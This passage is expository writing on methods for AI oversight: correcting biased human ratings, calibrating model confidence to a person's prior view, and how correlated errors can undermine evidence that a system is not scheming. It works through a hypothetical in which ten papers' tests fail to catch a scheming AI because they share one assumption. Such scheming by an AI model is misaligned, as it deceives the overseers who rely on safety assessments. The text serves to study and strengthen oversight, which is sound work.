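Many overseers already have a large set of human ratings and would like to use it instead of a random audit. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can mislead. The raters may not be the people whose judgment the developer wants, as when medical students rate summaries of doctors' visits but the developer wants to know what physicians would think. If the students also skip the complicated summaries, the ones they rate won't represent the full set. Missing ratings are common. In one dataset used in the paper, 19 of 123 raters had failed attention checks, and in another, 104 of 1,500 participants gave no ratings.

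Their correction starts with a model that predicts human ratings, partly from the opinions of an AI judge asked to imitate particular kinds of rater. It then uses the real ratings to correct the predictions:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\hat\mu(x_i)+\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s}\hat\alpha(x_j)\,[\,y_j-\hat\mu(x_j)\,]$$

The first sum averages the predictions μ̂ over the N_t items in the target. The second adds up the prediction errors on the N_s source items, each weighted by α̂, which adjusts for both the shift and the missing ratings and is zero where a rating is missing.

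Suppose the model predicts that people would approve 90% of the target answers. Its predictions are accurate for short rated answers and 20 points too high for long ones. If 20% of the rated answers and 80% of the target answers are long, each long rated answer gets a weight of 4, and the correction is 0.2 × 4 × (−0.20) = −0.16. The corrected estimate is 74%.

The method is called doubly robust because its estimate can be accurate if either the prediction model or the weights are good. Guerdan and colleagues tested it on simulated data, on conversations with AI-generated ratings in place of human ones, and on conversations that people had rated for harm. They varied the shift and the share of missing ratings, and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true average.

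| Method | Simulated data | AI-generated ratings | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the available ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Best earlier method | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust method | 100% | 93% | 86% |

Simply averaging the available ratings would nearly always have produced a narrow interval around the wrong number. Even the new method fell short of 95% on the human ratings.

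The correction works only for recorded differences, and it assumes that people with the same characteristics would give the same kind of item the same ratings in both places. If people find false claims easier to settle than true ones that look the same in the records, the weights can't reflect that. The method also estimates what people would say, and what they say may be wrong.

### Confidence that takes the person's view into account

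An overseer usually has some opinion of an answer before seeing the model's confidence. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that calibrated confidence can mislead a sensible person in this situation. An invented example with 100 answers in each row shows how.

| Person's confidence | Model's confidence | Answers that are right |
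|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 70% |
| Low | 80% | 60% |
| High | 60% | 50% |
| High | 80% | 100% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the answers it marks 60% are right, as are 80% of those it marks 80%. The person's confidence is also informative, because 65% of the answers the person doubts are right, compared with 75% of those the person is confident in. Suppose accepting an answer is worthwhile when its chance of being right is above 65%. For answers the person doubts, the best policy is then to accept those marked 60% and reject those marked 80%. People are unlikely to guess this policy, because it means trusting the model less when it is more confident.

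The remedy is to calibrate the model's confidence separately at each level of the person's confidence. The model would then report 70%, 60%, 50% and 100% for the four rows, and the person could accept everything above 65%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove a general result for yes-or-no decisions. If the model is multicalibrated over the levels of the person's confidence, then some policy that never trusts the model less when it is more confident comes close to the best possible use of both opinions. The levels don't overlap, so ordinary recalibration within each one is enough, but the person has to state a confidence before the model does.

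Their evidence comes from 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the United States, who gave their confidence before and after seeing a model's. Misalignment in the table is the largest drop in the true rate of "yes" from one group of cases to another in which the person's and the model's confidence in "yes" are both at least as high. The other columns give the AUROC.

| Task | Misalignment | Model alone | Person alone | Person with model |
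|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a city | 0.013 | 0.844 | 0.790 | 0.847 |
| Dating a painting | 0.058 | 0.867 | 0.727 | 0.820 |
| Detecting sarcasm | 0.224 | 0.899 | 0.825 | 0.865 |
| Guessing income | 0.298 | 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.799 |

People trusted the model more when it was more confident, whatever their initial opinion, as the theory assumes. They beat the model only on the best-aligned task, recognising cities, which also fits the theory. But the margin was tiny, and they almost matched the model on the worst-aligned task. The four tasks also differed in many other ways, so the results can't show that alignment was the cause. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urge caution because the data are observational and nobody varied the alignment within a single task.

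*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth, 2024) later extended the single exchange to a conversation in which the model and the person take turns revising their predictions until they nearly agree. Both must satisfy calibration conditions, which replace the older assumption that both are perfectly rational. This process can combine their knowledge but can't add information that neither has.

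Calibrating a model separately at each level of human confidence still requires known outcomes. On checkable tasks, it would at least show whether the model recognises wrong answers that people are confident in. But a person's "high confidence" may mean something quite different on a fifty-page argument outside their field than on the checked tasks, and the recalibrated figures would then be wrong.

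### Evidence that fails together

Suppose an overseer puts every research argument through three checks, each of which misses 10% of errors. If the misses are independent, the probability that an error gets through all three is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If the checks always miss the same errors, the probability is 10%, because the second and third checks catch nothing that the first one missed.

Reality is probably somewhere in between, but even a small shared weakness makes the calculation badly wrong. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of errors, and 5% of errors are of a kind that none of them can detect. If the checks are independent on the rest, together they miss just over 5% of errors, about fifty times the 0.1% expected if they were independent on all errors. Adding more checks with the same weakness would never bring the figure below 5%.

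Correlation has the opposite effect on an argument that needs all its steps. If an argument has 50 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 60% chance of being right. If the steps are either all right or all wrong, it has a 99% chance. If at most one step can be wrong, it has a 50% chance. So even with perfect calibration on each step, the argument's chance of being right could be anywhere from 50% to 99%. To narrow that range, the overseer needs to know how the errors are related.

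Bowkis and colleagues consider this problem one of the main reasons AI systems could produce a badly misleading safety assessment without any intent to deceive. They imagine ten research papers, each with evidence that the next AI system is not scheming. If all ten share a false assumption about how such systems work, they can all fail together.

A made-up example shows how much a shared assumption can matter. Suppose each of ten papers reports a test that a system always passes if it is not scheming and has a 60% chance of passing if it is. If the tests are independent and we start from even odds, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to 0.6%. Now suppose the tests all rely on an assumption that has an 80% chance of being true. If it is true, a scheming system passes each test half the time, independently. If it is false, a scheming system passes every test. The chance that a scheming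 system passes any one test is still 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 60%, so each paper taken alone is as strong evidence as before. But the chance that it passes all ten is now about 20%, so ten passes reduce the probability of scheming only to 17%.

Bowkis and colleagues trace such links to three sources: AI agents may share weights, training data and a reward model, human reviewers share biases, and research projects share methods and assumptions. The shared mistakes of the three coding agents described earlier give some support to the concern about agents. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has correlated errors too, but they claim the problem will probably be worse when copies of one system write most of the papers.

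Checking pairs of papers for common weaknesses is not enough to show how likely their results are to all be right. Suppose three results depend on two fair coin tosses. The first result is right if the first coin lands heads, the second if the second coin does, and the third if the coins differ. Each result is right half the time and any two are independent, but all three can never be right together. An overseer who assumed all three were independent would estimate a 12.5% chance that they were all right.

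Overseers could rely on a few decisive papers, whose links people can understand. But if an AI agent chooses those papers from a very large collection, the overseer has to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose having an agent write a small number of new studies that capture what the collection has established. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and the studies would be scored on how well it did. People would have less to read, but if the original papers share a false assumption, a good summary will reproduce it. Another suggestion, borrowed from safety engineering, is to draw the dependencies as a Bayesian network, a diagram of which uncertainties affect which. This makes the known links explicit but omits the unknown ones, which cause most of the problems.

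They also argue that existing oversight protocols can't recombine uncertain claims whose errors are linked. The corrected version of prover-estimator debate allows for linked errors, but it gives little reward to a correct argument that isn't stable.

An overseer could also ask the model for a single probability that every claim in a set is true, and calibrate that number on sets people can check. Bowkis and colleagues similarly propose testing agents' predictions on collections of correlated events. Multicalibration on single claims does not constrain these joint probabilities, so the overseer would have to include the sets as separate tasks. The test would soon expose a model that multiplied its confidences as if the claims were independent, provided the checkable claims share causes of error. It would not detect a false assumption that affects only the uncheckable claims.
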